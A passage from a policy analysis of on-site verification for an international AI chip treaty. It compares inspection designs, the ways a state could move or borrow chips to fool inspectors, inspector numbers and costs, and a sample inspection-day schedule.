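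The main weakness is the first 120 days, when states would be moving small groups of chips into larger data centers, so a truck full of servers would look normal. Inspectors could accompany some of these transfers, but probably not all of them.

Scher and colleagues also consider gathering the chips in stages, first from sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, then from those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that this might give states more chances to hide chips. Staging would also let a state show the same chips at a very large site in the first week and at a smaller one a month later. Inspectors could prevent this by recording serial numbers and sealing racks as they count.

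The draft allows lighter access at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. If inspectors could not see who came and went at such a site, it would be an ideal place to borrow chips from.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites a year in each country. Every member of an executive council, at first only the United States and China, must consent to an inspection. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and it would learn of the suspicion before the vote. If the council approved the inspection, the country would have another 24 hours to grant access. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site during that time, but the draft does not mention vehicles arriving.

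### A chip due back in 24 to 48 hours

Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper check for US export controls. The US government would pick chips from a register by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office. Owners would have to use an established delivery company, which makes it harder to ship from an unauthorized place. The government could lend replacements from a reserve while it examined the chips.

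If a chip arrives on time and passes examination, inspectors know that it exists and that its owner can still get hold of it. Meeting the deadline also suggests that the chip was already in the country, as export controls require, but it is weak evidence of which building the chip was in. If removal and packing took two hours, a truck averaging 60 km an hour could bring a chip from 1,300 km away within a day, and a plane could bring it from much farther.

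Suppose the inspectorate asks for 29 of the 200,000 chips in the earlier example, where the state has diverted 10%. The request will probably include about three diverted chips. The state takes three servers out of its hidden project for a few days, sends in the chips and passes the test. The request would catch a state only if the state could not get the chips back in time, for instance because it had sold them abroad.

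A stricter version would be more useful against covering moves. The inspectorate could send a courier to the declared site and ask for the chip there within 30 minutes. Fetching a server from 30 km away takes just over an hour in the fastest estimate. A chip hidden in a building next door could still be brought over in time unless someone watched the entrances.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe video walkthroughs, scheduled in advance, in which an auditor tells staff where to point a camera and which servers to open. If the auditor called without warning, one office could check many sites at once with no travel. Staff could still film the wrong building or use AI to fake the video. Starting each walk at the street and asking staff to hold up a code would make this harder.

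| Design | Could a state pass by borrowing? | Could it pass by recalling hidden chips? | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit: random chips, examined for snapshots | Only with copied identifiers | Yes, if it can restore the chips' records without leaving marks | Naming chips inside the server room |
| Baker: random chips at a named site | Only with copied identifiers | Only if it beats the notice and the cameras | Cameras at every entrance from the start |
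| Scher and colleagues: continuous monitoring | Probably not, once monitoring is in place | Probably not, once monitoring is in place | A simultaneous first count |
| Avellar and Grunewald: return within 24 to 48 hours | Only with copied identifiers | Usually | Handover at the declared site within 30 minutes |

### Repairs, replacements and sales

Chips also move for ordinary reasons, and a state could use any of these to explain away missing chips. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If every failure took a whole server away for two weeks, fewer than two servers would be away on an average day, and seven or more would be away on only about one day in 500. An operator could not plausibly blame repairs for 100 missing servers. Newer machines may fail more often, so inspectors should use each site's own repair record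 to decide how many missing servers to allow.

The draft treaty's 14-day notice for transfers works for sales and planned moves but is too slow for repairs. Operators could instead keep listed spares on site and log each swap the same day. Broken servers would stay in a sealed cage until a monthly collection, so none would need to leave at short notice.

Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips just by saying it had scrapped them. Shavit would have inspectors investigate if an owner reported losing a large number of chips at once.

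Transfers also need a delivery deadline, so that a state cannot list missing chips as "in transit" forever. The draft allows states to report emergency transfers afterwards, which would make it easy to pass off a move meant to deceive inspectors as an emergency. An inspectorate could respond to every emergency transfer by immediately counting the chips at both sites.

As with the serial list, operators have to declare every transfer before the inspectorate draws its sites.

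### How many inspectors, and at what price

Suppose a team has ten people: a leader, two inspectors at the exits, two who review camera footage, two pairs who read serial numbers, and one who checks records. For comparison, counting the material at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA publication that Baker quotes. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors in 2020.

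The table uses the earlier example, in which two of 20 sites are empty and the state gets no usable notice.

| Sites visited at once | Inspectors needed | Compared with the IAEA's 275 | Chance of finding an empty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 15% | 37% |
| 6 | 60 | 22% | 52% |
| 16 | 160 | 58% | 97% |
| 19 | 190 | 69% | 100% |

More sites would not necessarily require many more teams. If a state had 335 sites, the low estimate for the whole world, and had emptied 34 of them, 16 teams would still have about an 83% chance of finding an empty one. Having many sites raises the cost of inspection mainly when only a few have been emptied. If only two of the 335 were empty, even 34 teams would have just a 19% chance.

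Simultaneous visits need many inspectors on the same morning but little of their time over a year. If each visit takes four days including travel, sending 40 inspectors to cover four sites at once, four times a year, uses 640 inspector-days. IAEA inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field in 2018, or about 50 each. At that rate, 13 inspectors could supply the 640 days, but the inspectorate would still need 40 people for each round. It could train part-time inspectors, or give full-time inspectors other work between rounds, such as reviewing footage.

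The IAEA's regular safeguards budget that year was €138.6 million, or about €10,000 per day in the field, including laboratories and equipment. At that rate, the 640 days would cost about €6.5 million a year. The 200,000 chips would be worth $6.8 billion at the average price in Megaspeed's customs records, so inspecting them would cost roughly 0.1% of their value each year. Visiting 16 sites at once would cost four times as much. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring equipment, suggests that governments and companies are likely to accept verification that costs less than 10% of what the hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. After travel and salaries, most of that allowance would be left for cameras and seals.

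Shavit and Baker estimate the work by counting chips. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days with 90% probability would take about 232,000 examinations a year. If each inspector did 1,000 examinations a year, this would require about 232 inspectors.

Baker assumes a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, which would take 58 to 580 people at Shavit's pace. Baker separately estimates the cost of interrupted work at 0.006% of world economic output, compared with 0.002% for IAEA inspections, and calls both figures rough.

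Neither estimate accounts for the need to inspect several sites on the same day. Baker's also covers only large violations, so it excludes the work of finding a few hundred missing chips.

### Inspectors who live nearby

Resident inspectors could reduce a state's effective notice of an inspection to minutes, because they would not need flights or visas that the state could monitor before each inspection. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Placing two at each of 20 data centers would require 40 people, as many as four traveling teams.

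With resident inspectors in place, headquarters could message everyone at noon and have all 20 sites checked at once. Each pair of inspectors would ask to see 60 chips, chosen by serial number from its site's list. At three minutes per chip, this would take three hours, and if 5% of the listed chips were missing, the check would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Traveling teams could cover only four of those sites.

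Two resident inspectors cannot watch a building for all 168 hours of a week, so cameras would have to cover nights. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people per site, or 100 for 20 sites. Resident inspectors may also grow friendly with the staff they check, so the inspectorate could regularly move inspectors between sites and occasionally send a traveling team to repeat their work.

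A cheaper arrangement is to base inspectors in a few cities within about three hours' drive of every site. The state would know that inspectors were in the region but not which site they would visit on a given morning.

### Objections and replies

Companies and armies will worry about inspectors learning their secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance may make a state less secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. But to check whether chips have been moved to deceive them, inspectors need to see only serial numbers, entrances and chips' replies to identity checks, not models or customers' data. Where a chip has to leave the building, Shavit suggests removing the storage first. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust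 AI compute verification* suggests using teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch each other, which would make spying harder.

Sensitive sites could keep inspectors out of their server rooms for most of the year, but their entrances would need the same monitoring as every other site's. Otherwise, other sites could freely borrow their chips.

Interrupting service for inspections would cost little compared with the value of the chips. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 out of use for a day. If inspectors examined 60 chips at each of four sites, the lost computing time would be worth about $1.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, or 0.02% of the value of the 200,000 chips. Reading a label on the outside of a running server would cost almost nothing. Opening machines is more expensive, but inspectors could open only a few.

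Governments may object that unannounced visits by foreign inspectors violate their sovereignty. Many already accept something similar under IAEA safeguards agreements, which covered 183 states in 2018, although the IAEA gives notice of most visits. A state could reasonably want a say in who inspects it, and the draft treaty requires both the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection to approve the team. For unannounced visits, they would have to approve a standing list of inspectors in advance, because asking for approval before each visit would warn the inspected state.

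Visas and flights are harder to keep quiet. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors receive multiple-entry visas, so they do not have to apply before each trip. Sending decoy teams to extra sites would achieve little. A state with 180,000 chips left can fill any 18 of its 20 sites, so eight apparent inspection trips would be no more of a problem for it than four. Basing inspectors in the country, and freezing movement at every declared site as soon as a team sets out, would help more.

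Moving dozens of the newest racks overnight would be difficult because they are so heavy, but the fastest estimate for putting 10,000 chips in place was under ten hours. The racks' weight suggests that a few hours' notice would be too short for anyone to fill large gaps, though a week's notice would still not be safe.

A large move also needs hundreds of workers, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programs and staff interviews as separate layers of verification that need little new technology. It describes their effectiveness as uncertain because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Moving chips repeatedly to deceive inspectors would involve far more people than a project that stayed hidden in one building.

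### An inspection day

The following schedule combines these measures for a country with 20 declared sites of 10,000 chips each. The inspectorate has four teams of ten people, based within three hours' travel of every site, and sealed cameras at every entrance.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The register closes. Transfers and repairs that operators report after midnight do not count that day. |
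| 05:45 | Headquarters draws four of the 20 sites by lot and gives each team leader one name. |
| 06:00 | The teams set out. The state learns that an inspection has begun, but not where. A movement freeze starts at all 20 sites, and every declared chip receives an electronic identity challenge. |
| 09:00 | The leaders name the four sites at the gates, all at the same minute. Two inspectors at each site take over the exits, and two start reviewing the camera footage. |
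| 09:15 | Two pairs enter the server hall with 60 serial numbers from the site's list, each in a different server. At four minutes per number, they finish in two hours. |
| 11:15 | The pairs count all 1,250 servers. At ten seconds per server, this takes a little under two hours. |
| 13:00 | They reread any numbers that did not match, compare absent servers with the repair log, and test six servers through their own cable. |
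| 15:00 | The records inspector compares three months of electricity use with the declared number of chips. The leader interviews loading-dock workers one at a time. |
| 17:00 | Headquarters compares the results from the four sites and lifts the freeze. |

Suppose the draw includes site A, whose chips are all in a hidden building 30 km away. The state can guess at 06:00 that A may be on the list, which gives it three hours, until 09:00, to return them. In the fastest estimate, its crews take an hour to assemble and can return about 3,000 of the 10,000 chips in that time. The cameras record the trucks, and chips that arrive after the freeze do not count. Even without the footage, about 42 of the 60 numbers would be missing.

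If the state had learned of the plan two days earlier, it could have all the chips back in their racks by midnight. The inspectors would then find nothing wrong when they counted the chips, checked the serial numbers and ran the cable test. They would have to rely on footage of the trucks arriving, and on electricity records showing that the site had used almost no power for months.

If the state had instead filled half of A's racks with dummies carrying copied labels, the serial numbers would match. But inspectors who chose six servers at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one dummy, which would fail the identity challenge.

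At midnight all 20 sites go back into the draw, including the four the teams just visited. The inspectors stay at their bases because the next draw could send them back to site A in the morning.
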